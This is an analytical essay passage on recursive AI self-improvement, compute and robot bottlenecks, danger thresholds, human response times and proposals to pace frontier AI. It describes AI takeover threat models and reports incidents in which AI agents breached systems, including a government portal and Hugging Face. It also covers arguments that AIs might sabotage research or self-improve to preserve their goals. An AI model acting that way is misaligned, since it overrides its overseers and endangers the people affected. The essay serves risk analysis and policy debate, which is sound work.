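Power is the other large requirement. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. If the number of chips keeps growing 1.65-fold a year and each uses as much power as now, total demand will pass 100 gigawatts in under five years. That would be only about 3% of the world's present electricity output. The harder problem is building generators and grid connections quickly enough where data centres need them.

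### When software gets ahead of hardware

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models what happens if power, cooling and data centres can't keep up with software. It sets one level of ability for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, and a higher one for superintelligence, which it assumes needs 100 times as much compute. It also assumes that the available infrastructure supports about 28% more compute each year. In its scenario, software reaches the AGI level after about 13 years and superintelligence about 12 years later, but nobody can deploy either system until there is enough hardware to run it.

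The result depends on how much hardware exists when the software reaches the AGI level. The table gives the delays that follow from the model's equations.

| Hardware available, compared with what AGI needs | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much | None | None |
| 2 times as much | None | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 times as much | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

Hardware would matter much more if software improved faster. In the model's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than half a year. Under the same hardware assumptions, the infrastructure for superintelligence would take another ten years to build, even with eight times the hardware AGI needs. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, it would take just under three years.

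All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows whether superintelligence would need 100 times as much compute as AGI. If better software reduced that to eight times, the hardware in the first row would already be enough. The model could also underestimate the delay, because in it software keeps improving at the same rate while hardware falls behind. If the missing hardware was needed to run AI researchers or their experiments, software would improve more slowly too.

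### An industrial explosion

Robots might eventually take over building factories and power stations. An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical production in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year with that year's production methods, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

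Today's economy grows much more slowly than an automated one could because it can't manufacture workers. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since extra factories would have nobody to run them. An automated economy could build its own workforce and reinvest most of its output. Binder calculates that reinvesting only half would still double output every 20 months. He estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

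The early stages would be slower, because there are few capable robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then double again in another two. He expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years.

Denain and Rivière are more cautious. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world's entire output of the precision gears used in robot joints would supply only about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Ten million robots working around the clock would work as many hours as about 40 million people, or roughly 1% of the world's workforce. These estimates assume that people manage the expansion,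 and they don't include robots building other robots, so an advanced AI might expand production faster.

Binder's annual doubling is a reasonable estimate for an economy that is already automated, but it is less useful for predicting the supply of AI chips in the first few years. His tables group many products together, while advanced chips depend on some that are very hard to replace. For example, ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced circuits. An industrial explosion is therefore unlikely to add much AI hardware in its first two or three years, though it could add an enormous amount later.

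### Where people could slow growth

Most ways to add hardware need the cooperation of people outside the laboratory.

| Route | Shortest likely delay | Who could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| More copies on the same cluster | Minutes | The company that runs the cluster |
| Renting computers | Minutes to months | Cloud companies and banks |
| Buying existing types of chip | About three months after sale | Chip companies and governments that control exports |
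| Better chip designs | Half a year | Chip designers and manufacturers |
| New factories and power stations | One to four years | Equipment makers, builders, electricity companies and planning authorities |
| Factories built and run by robots | Several years | Governments, and the people who supply the first robots |

The faster routes need fewer people, so they are harder to block. An AI could rent computers under a false identity or break into them. Hall thought an AI running on stolen computers could probably spend no more than 10% of its resources on research, but he gave no calculation. Building enough factories for 10 million humanoid robots a year would be very hard to do in secret, because by Denain and Rivière's estimate it would take about 40,000 construction workers, and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories.

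People who could refuse to help add hardware might not, because they have strong reasons to help. Chip companies and builders profit from the expansion, and governments want the industrial and military power it brings. Binder thinks regulation would slow automation but probably couldn't stop it. If one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become much richer, so there would always be a temptation to allow them.

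That is a good argument against relying on a permanent ban. A delay of a few years is more realistic, at least for advanced chips, because a handful of companies control essential steps in making them. Their control would weaken as robots and AI systems learned to do the same work. A delay also wouldn't affect the chips already in data centres, where an AI could keep running copies of itself and improving its software.

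## How fast is fast enough to be dangerous

Whether an AI improves fast enough to be dangerous depends on how far it is from being able to do serious harm, and on whether people or rival AI systems can react before it gets there. An AI whose ability doubles every four months would double six times while a parliament spent two years passing a law, but would barely change in the minute an engineer needs to shut down a server.

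### The danger threshold

The danger threshold depends on what sort of irreversible harm we have in mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a very high threshold, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. An AI, company or government has this advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it take complete control of the world.

A less capable AI could still cause a catastrophe without ever controlling the world, as Sotala points out in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019). For example, it might launch an attack that killed most of humanity and destroyed the AI as well. Sotala therefore defines a major strategic advantage as enough technological and other strength to put human society at risk of catastrophe. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković have suggested that ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage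 would clearly count as a global catastrophe.

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It could have killed millions of people but probably couldn't have ruled the world, so its strategic advantage was major but probably not decisive.

Nobody can quantify the ability an AI would need to gain either advantage. A decisive advantage takes more, because the AI would have to overcome the combined resistance of governments, armies and other AI systems, and the stronger they are, the more ability it needs. A major advantage might take only one or two dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers or designing pathogens. Sotala allows that such skills could appear at any level of ability between today's narrow systems and superintelligence.

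An AI might also act before it could be sure of winning. Sotala suggests in his 2018 summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, that it might only want enough independence to defend itself against more powerful AIs that came later, rather than to take over the world. If it moved too early, its plan could fail and still kill hundreds of millions of people.

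The danger threshold is better set at the lower level, because deaths at that level would be irreversible whether or not the AI went on to rule. An AI has to stay ahead of its rivals to control the world, but it can cause a catastrophe without any lead if people respond too slowly.

AI could become dangerous even if it gains power slowly. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage, one of which is gradual. In that scenario, businesses and governments hand over more and more decisions because they benefit from doing so, until AI systems hold most of the power. People would have plenty of time to respond, but they might not want to.

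### Response time

Response time is how long people need to notice a dangerous change, decide what to do and do it. A company that catches one of its agents misbehaving may be able to stop it in minutes. If the problem needs a new law or treaty, the decision alone can take years.

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

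Ord uses a simple example to show that progress can be dangerously fast without an explosion. Suppose people working alone would bring AI to ability A(t) after t years, but with AI's help it reaches A(10t) instead. The curve keeps its shape, so exponential growth is still exponential, but each year now brings a decade of progress. The four years in Amodei's example would shrink to less than five months. A law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of progress.

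Faster AI progress is more dangerous if other work doesn't speed up equally, and Ord expects the work that creates risks to speed up more than the work that reduces them. AI systems could help with safety research, but discussion inside a company and society's efforts to understand what is happening still depend on people. He also worries that a single AI with harmful aims could corrupt all its successors.

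Faster progress would also leave fewer chances to learn from mistakes. If a company releases a model every four months and ability doubles in that time, each model is twice as capable as the last. If progress were ten times faster and the release schedule stayed the same, each model would be about a thousand times as capable as the last. People might then have no moderately dangerous model to learn from before a very dangerous one was released.

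### The lead over rivals

If ability doubles every four months, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival leads by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. At ten times that pace, with the same three-month head start, it would lead by a factor of 2^7.5, or about 180.

In chess, for example, if each tenfold gain in effective compute adds 200 Elo points, a 1.7-fold lead is worth about 45 points, enough to win 56% of games, ignoring draws. A 180-fold lead is worth about 450 points, enough to win 93%.

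A decisive advantage would require a lead over everyone else combined. Suppose a company has 1.5 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. If its software is 1.7 times as efficient as everyone else's, it has the effective compute of about 2.5 million chips, compared with 14.5 million for the rest of the world. If its software is 180 times as efficient, it has the equivalent of 270 million chips, more than 18 times the rest of the world's total. The company could plausibly turn a lead of that size into military and political power, although effective compute is not the same as either.

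The 180-fold figure assumes that the rival stays three calendar months behind. If the leader's pace rises tenfold and the rival's does the same three months later, the gap grows from 1.7-fold to 180-fold over those three months and stays there. But if both speed up on the same day, perhaps because they use the same commercial AI system for their research, the leader remains only 1.7 times ahead, and its lead in time shrinks from three months to nine days.

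Faster progress widens the gap between the leader and its rival only if the leader can keep the cause of its speed-up secret for a while. Leaks, theft and published research all make that harder. A ceiling on progress would also help the rival, which could catch up within three months of the leader reaching it.

### How fast AI is improving now

The best-known measure of pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes successfully half the time. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives that figure, and in May the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success.

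The choice between these figures matters little at the present pace but a great deal if progress speeds up. The table shows how large a three-month lead would be.

| Doubling time | At this pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0× | 4.1× | 1,200× |
| 4 months | 1.7× | 2.8× | 180× |
| 196 days | 1.4× | 1.9× | 25× |

The horizon is least reliable for the most capable models. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The horizon is therefore a poor measure of whether progress has sped up since then. A doubled horizon also does not mean that an AI is twice as dangerous, because the tasks are mostly routine computer work.

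For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That is roughly two years of progress in one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

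The size of the speed-up is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index also favours tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing that evidence could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

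The measured speed-up is about twofold, compared with Ord's tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it has little confidence in that conclusion.

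Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration, so rivals could not buy access to them. At least one condition for a widening lead therefore already exists.

### How long people took to respond in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. The delay may include time before anyone noticed and time when somebody knew but had not yet told the government.

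People found out sooner in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

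These cases are good evidence that noticing and reporting a problem can take weeks or months, even when the AI belongs to a company with strong reasons to watch it. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and that it did minimal economic damage. Opening private files doesn't show that an agent could do irreversible harm. A late report to a government doesn't prove that the company was late to stop the agent. People would probably respond faster to an obvious emergency, but an AI with harmful aims might hide what it was doing, which would make it harder to notice.

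Amodei thinks that a more capable group of agents, equally willing to ignore its instructions, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but well short of the ten trillion dollars that would clearly make it a global catastrophe. If ability doubles every four months, his estimate, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, implies agents about three to eight times as capable as those in July. At ten times the present pace, the same progress would take 18 to 36 days.

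One way to compare the pace of AI gains with the speed of the response is "breakout time", a nuclear arms control term for how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* applies the idea to AI. Because each new model speeds up work on its successor, the post recommends thresholds that regulators can lower as circumstances change.

The table shows how low the warning levels might have to be, as a share of the danger threshold, for people to finish responding in time. It assumes that AI ability now doubles every four months.

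| Response time | Present pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| 84 days | 62% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 2 years | 1.6% | 0.02% | Practically zero |

With an 84-day response and a tenfold speed-up, people would have to act when the AI had less than a hundredth of the ability that would make it dangerous. It would be hard to convince anyone that such a system was an emergency. The calculation depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time, so cutting the response from 84 days to nine would help about as much as slowing the AI's improvement ninefold.

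### Reporting and capping the pace

Rules about pace are practical because they don't require anyone to know how capable AI could eventually become. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining, which gives a model its general knowledge, and for later training on problems whose answers a program can check. If a company's generation time shrank from four months to one, outsiders would learn that the loop was speeding up, even if they had not seen the latest model.

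Reporting alone wouldn't slow anything down. Companies might also object that the figures would help their competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

Ord also lists a stronger measure, a limit on how much capability may increase each month. If capability doubles every four months, it rises by about 19% a month. A cap of 10% would lengthen the doubling time to just over seven months, and a three-month lead would then mean only 1.3 times the capability.

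It is hard to decide what the 10% should refer to. A rise in Elo rating from 2,000 to 2,100 is only 5%, but it raises the odds of beating a fixed opponent by 78%, so the same month's work could be legal if the cap applies to ratings but illegal if it applies to odds. METR's time horizon would be a poor basis for a cap as long as it can't measure the best models. A company also may not know how much a model has improved until it has trained it, and by then the more capable system already exists.

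Ord also mentions compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a similar idea. The group, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when companies in one country, or worldwide, develop AI above a specified level. The phrase comes from an open letter whose signatories want government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They are asking for preparation for a slowdown, which is a more modest request than asking for one to begin.

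The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. One objection is that no existing law clearly gives anyone that power, and Congress could not pass a new one before the dates in the group's own forecasts. If the objection is right, the response time includes the time it takes to pass a law, and governments would need to create the power well before they wanted to use it.

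### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's September 2026 essay sets out three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those problems directly. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

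If AI is one year from a critical level of capability at the present pace, delaying that point by a year requires halving the pace, and delaying it by two years requires cutting the pace to a third. A slowdown that starts later has to be more severe to gain the same amount of time.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei published it on 30 November, 79 days after the September essay, and still describes it as an early outline.

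The speed limit would require a company to wait after training a powerful new model before using it to develop a more advanced one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives the proposed legal waiting period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. It could lengthen this wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and it has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

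A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. Suppose a round of self-improvement now takes four months, and AI might eventually cut this to 12 days. If each round brings the same gain and no other progress happens during the wait, a waiting period has the following effect:

| Waiting period | Pace with four-month rounds | Pace with 12-day rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10 |
| 14 days | 0.90 | 4.7 |
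| 60 days | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 90 days | 0.57 | 1.2 |

All figures are multiples of the present pace. The 14-day wait barely affects progress now, but would more than halve a tenfold speed-up, and a 90-day wait would almost cancel it. The rule has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is a strength of the proposal. But the table is optimistic about the rule's effect, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, and a company could respond by making fewer but larger improvements.

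The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait Amodei offers is absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks the offer amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, the same time the Australian government took to hear about the files.

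Häggström is right that the voluntary wait would add very little time. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei wants. But extra time helps only if researchers use it to solve the safety problems. If they can't, AI will still reach the threshold with those problems unsolved, just later.

This is the main argument for a ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation for this last belief. Zvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included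 every country.

Zvi supports much of the plan but doubts that companies will have to take it seriously. A company could write a risk report that met the law's requirements without revealing much, and an audit achieves little if nothing happens when a company fails it. He also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they were promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. METR's review of Anthropic was a separate project, but its redactions show how the same conflict can arise.

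HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, claims instead that the rules would protect Anthropic from competition, because the evaluators would come from organisations connected to the company through funding and personal relationships. A self-interested proposal can still be good, and a waiting period would apply to Anthropic too. But the objection is a sound reason for governments to choose and pay the evaluators.

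Elon Musk, who endorsed the September essay, thought that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them could reduce misuse by customers but would not slow self-improvement, which at Anthropic already relies on unreleased models.

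A company that slows down to gain response time also loses some of its lead if its rivals carry on. Six waits of 14 days would use up nearly all of a three-month lead, and six waits of 90 days would leave the company about 15 months behind. Long waits therefore depend on rivals accepting the same rule. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wants to protect their lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

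The early political response was discouraging. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This could help each government hear about a dangerous incident within hours, though it would not slow AI down.

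## The argument that bounded gains suffice for danger

People who fear fast self-improvement have often said they don't expect it to continue forever. LessWrong members made this point in 2010, in an exchange that contains most of the later argument.

### The 2010 exchange

In *The Curve of Capability*, the forum member rwallace argued that each doubling of resources tends to produce the same gain in ability. Rwallace had added half a megabyte of memory to one computer in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to another some twenty years later. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times as large, but the two felt much the same because each doubled the machine's memory. Chess programs, rockets and animal brains seemed to follow the same rule. Rwallace accepted that computers already helped design their successors, but argued that this had produced only steady exponential growth and expected nothing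 faster from AI.

One commenter answered that a multi-step process can go no faster than its slowest step, which in chip design was probably the work of unimproved human brains. As this commenter understood it, the claim about runaway AI never meant unlimited speed, "only fast enough that humans have no hope of keeping up". Another commenter doubted that truly recursive growth would happen, but thought the case for making AI safe was just as strong if self-modifying AIs could improve no further after one or two rounds.

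Rwallace answered elsewhere in the thread that some bottleneck will always remain outside the part that is improving, if only because an AI's information ultimately comes from the real world. This is true, but the remaining bottleneck may not protect anyone. While people do an essential part of the research, progress has to stay at a pace they can follow. Once they no longer do, as the first commenter pointed out, nothing guarantees that another bottleneck will hold progress to that pace.

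The argument is harder to make if gains stop after one or two rounds. If the danger threshold were 100 times the AI's starting ability, two rounds would be enough only if each brought a tenfold gain. If each round doubled its ability, the AI would need seven rounds.

The rule about doublings also has exceptions. A commenter cited RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers published in 1977 as a challenge. An early estimate put the time to factor it at about 10¹⁵ years, but volunteers factored it in 1994, largely because mathematicians had found better algorithms.

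AISafety.info's *Is recursive self-improvement possible?* argues that the danger comes from "even fairly modest, concrete and reasonable improvements" rather than infinite ones. Such modest improvements might take an AI past the point where people can control it.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every recursive process in the Earth's history has met some limit, or the planet would not still exist in its current form. But the limit can come too late to prevent enormous change, as with human population growth. More than two billion years ago, oxygen-producing bacteria transformed the atmosphere, probably poisoning much of the life at the time.

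### Five premises

Written out in full, the reply to the objection from finite hardware has five premises:

1. There is a danger threshold, a level of ability at which an AI with harmful aims could do irreversible harm.
2. The highest level the AI can reach is above that threshold.
3. The AI climbs from a level that seems safe to the threshold in less than people's response time.
4. No rival, defender or institution is strong enough to stop it when it gets there.
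5. The AI has harmful aims and an opportunity to act on them.

If all five premises are true, the AI can do irreversible harm before anyone stops it. None of them requires growth to be unbounded, or even to accelerate, so a proof that every AI on finite hardware has a ceiling doesn't contradict any of them. To use a ceiling against this argument, a critic has to show that the ceiling is below the danger threshold.

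The argument needs all five premises, which makes it easier to attack than its supporters sometimes suggest. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were. In practice the premises are not independent. For example, an AI far above the threshold would also be harder to stop.

### Does intelligence bring enough power?

The reachable level could be low because of the diminishing returns that Thorstad describes, or because of the stagnation that Chollet predicts in *The Singularity is not coming* for any self-improving AI without exponentially growing computing resources. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) raise a different doubt. They think that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence alone brings little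 of it. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, mainly because of better technology, not better brains. AI is part of that technology, and people can use it to increase their own power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are few real-world tasks where AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. For instance, chance events limit how well anyone can predict an election, so they expect a trained team with simple tools to do about as well as any AI.

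This is a good argument about elections, but it doesn't apply to every dangerous skill. If a program has a flaw, chance does not stop a better searcher from finding it. An AI also doesn't have to reinvent the technology that made people powerful. It could use existing computers, banks and laboratories if it had access to them.

Running many copies of a model can also make up for each copy being less than brilliant. The 29,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could run about 25,000 copies. If each were only as good as a competent security researcher, they could examine 25,000 programs at once. AI may therefore become dangerous without any single copy being more intelligent than the best people.

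### How quickly can thought become action?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They treat inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products as separate stages. American factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is especially slow in hospitals and other organisations where mistakes can kill.

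Slow adoption limits how quickly people benefit from AI and how soon they put it in charge of anything important, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for other people to adopt it. Slow adoption can also help an attacker. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected about 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

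Experiments could slow a harmful AI more reliably. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides a fast catastrophe into a chain of six conditions and argues that its weak link is the time needed to learn new facts about the physical world. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, built a simulation to test this. Agents search for useful discoveries among many ideas, most of them worthless. An agent with intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

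π = β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose a superintelligent agent has β = 0.9 and an ordinary one has β = 0.1. If a tenth of the ideas are useful, their chances of picking a useful one are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligent agent makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas get rarer, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it. In a simulation where each test took as long as a physical experiment, the superintelligent agent finished 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where tests were 100 times faster.

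The ninefold limit follows from the values Luuk chose for β, so it is not an estimate of how much faster a real AI would be. In the model, intelligence affects only which idea an agent tests next. A real researcher could also design more informative experiments, run several at once, or replace some with calculation. The more important finding is that an agent has to wait for its tests however well it chooses them.

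Even a ninefold speed-up could be dangerous. At 8.9 times the speed, research that would take people two years would take 82 days, slightly less than the 84 days it took the Australian government in 2026 to learn that an AI agent had opened its files. Research that would take people fifty years would still take more than five and a half. Slow experiments therefore protect well against weapons that need decades of new science, but much less against those that need only a little more than people already know.

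Luuk accepts that two other routes could be fast. An AI might do its damage entirely through computers, where tests take seconds. Or the means of causing a catastrophe might already exist, with only a password or permission stopping the AI from using it.

### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

Self-improvement might never begin if AI systems had good reasons to refuse it, as the law professor Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People worry that an AI more capable than they are will have different goals and push them aside. Salib points out that an AI would have the same reason to worry about its own improved successor.

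He imagines an AI that earns rewards in training for making paper clips. It makes them by bending wire and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting them from molten metal is more efficient and comes to value casting. From the first AI's point of view, the successor is a dangerous rival that wastes metal.

Something similar has happened in experiments. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world, where each chest needed a key and there were always more chests than keys. When they then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for, because it had learned to value the keys themselves.

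Salib thinks noticing this risk is easier than improving an AI, and that making sure the successor keeps the same goals (the alignment problem) is harder than either. Most people can understand the risk, but few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if AI systems have any influence over it, and will not resume until they or people solve alignment.

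He concedes that people might keep improving AI themselves, and that his argument doesn't cover tool-like systems with no model of their own goals. Both exceptions matter a great deal, since current systems already do part of the work of building their successors at people's request. He also concedes that an AI could make improvements that carry less risk to its goals, such as edits to the software around its model.

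Salib also expects people to switch off old models once they have better ones, which he gives as a reason for AI systems to sabotage human research. It could equally be a reason for them to improve themselves. If an AI thinks there is a 70% chance that people will soon replace it with a model that doesn't share its goals, then doing nothing gives its goals a 30% chance of surviving. If it first builds a successor that has an even chance of sharing its goals, that rises to 50%.

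Salib's conclusion is more reassuring about superintelligence than about catastrophe. He accepts that AI systems short of superintelligence could do harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. If AI becomes dangerous near human ability, a plateau at that level would come too late to prevent the danger. He also thinks AI systems might secretly put bugs in researchers' code to prevent progress, and systems that did this would already be out of control.

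### Rivals that grow together

Robin Hanson doubts that one AI could pull far enough ahead of the others to dominate them. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, and MIRI later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that secretly develops tools and uses each one to improve the others, until it can suddenly enter most industries and undercut its competitors. He asks why anyone who would refuse to invest in UberTool should believe the same story about an AI.

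The nearest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thinks a tool needs thousands of small insights before it becomes useful, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

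He also lists factors that keep competitors close together, such as shared standards and leaks of information. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, and he attributes this more even spread mainly to leaks. Rwallace similarly argues that other species could not copy the genes that made people intelligent, whereas engineers copy each other all the time.

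Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools fed back into their own improvement too slowly. People still had to do the inventing, and the tools did not make people's brains any better. He adds that two companies can use the same idea, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs out of them.

Hanson's evidence is a good reason to doubt that a small team could take over the world with a few clever ideas. It is less relevant to an AI that can supply thousands of small insights itself, and Engelbart is only one case.

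Even if Hanson is right, rivals that grow together can all pass the danger threshold. Suppose ten AIs are above it and each has an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 18% per year. Rivals make people safer only if they are willing and able to stop each other. Countries with nuclear weapons have deterred each other for decades, but deterrence works only if the attacker fears retaliation and the victim can tell who attacked. Copies of the same model may also share faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to one company, and they joined the same attack instead of preventing it.

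### Defenders with AI

People can also use AI to defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders more than attackers, because a company can run them on its own code before releasing it. An AI that finds flaws faster would help in the same way. A program has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who keeps removing them could leave attackers very few to find.

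The defender has to be thorough, though. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws, the defender has a 99% chance of fixing each one, and an attacker has an even chance of finding each flaw that remains. If these chances are independent, the attacker still has about a 39% chance of getting in. If the defender's chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99.9%, the attacker's chance falls to about 5%. Better AI could make that extra work practical, but only if the defender has a model about as good as the attacker's and installs the fixes promptly.

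Defence against disease depends less on intelligence. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. The company spent most of that time testing the vaccine and preparing to manufacture it, and a better designer could not have sped up that work much. An attacker also needs a laboratory and some way to test a new pathogen, but it doesn't have to prove that its product is safe.

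AI will probably strengthen defenders, but not equally in every field, and an attacker needs only one field where defence is slow. AI would help defenders most if they got access to new models before anyone else and used that time to find and fix weaknesses.

### Aims and opportunity

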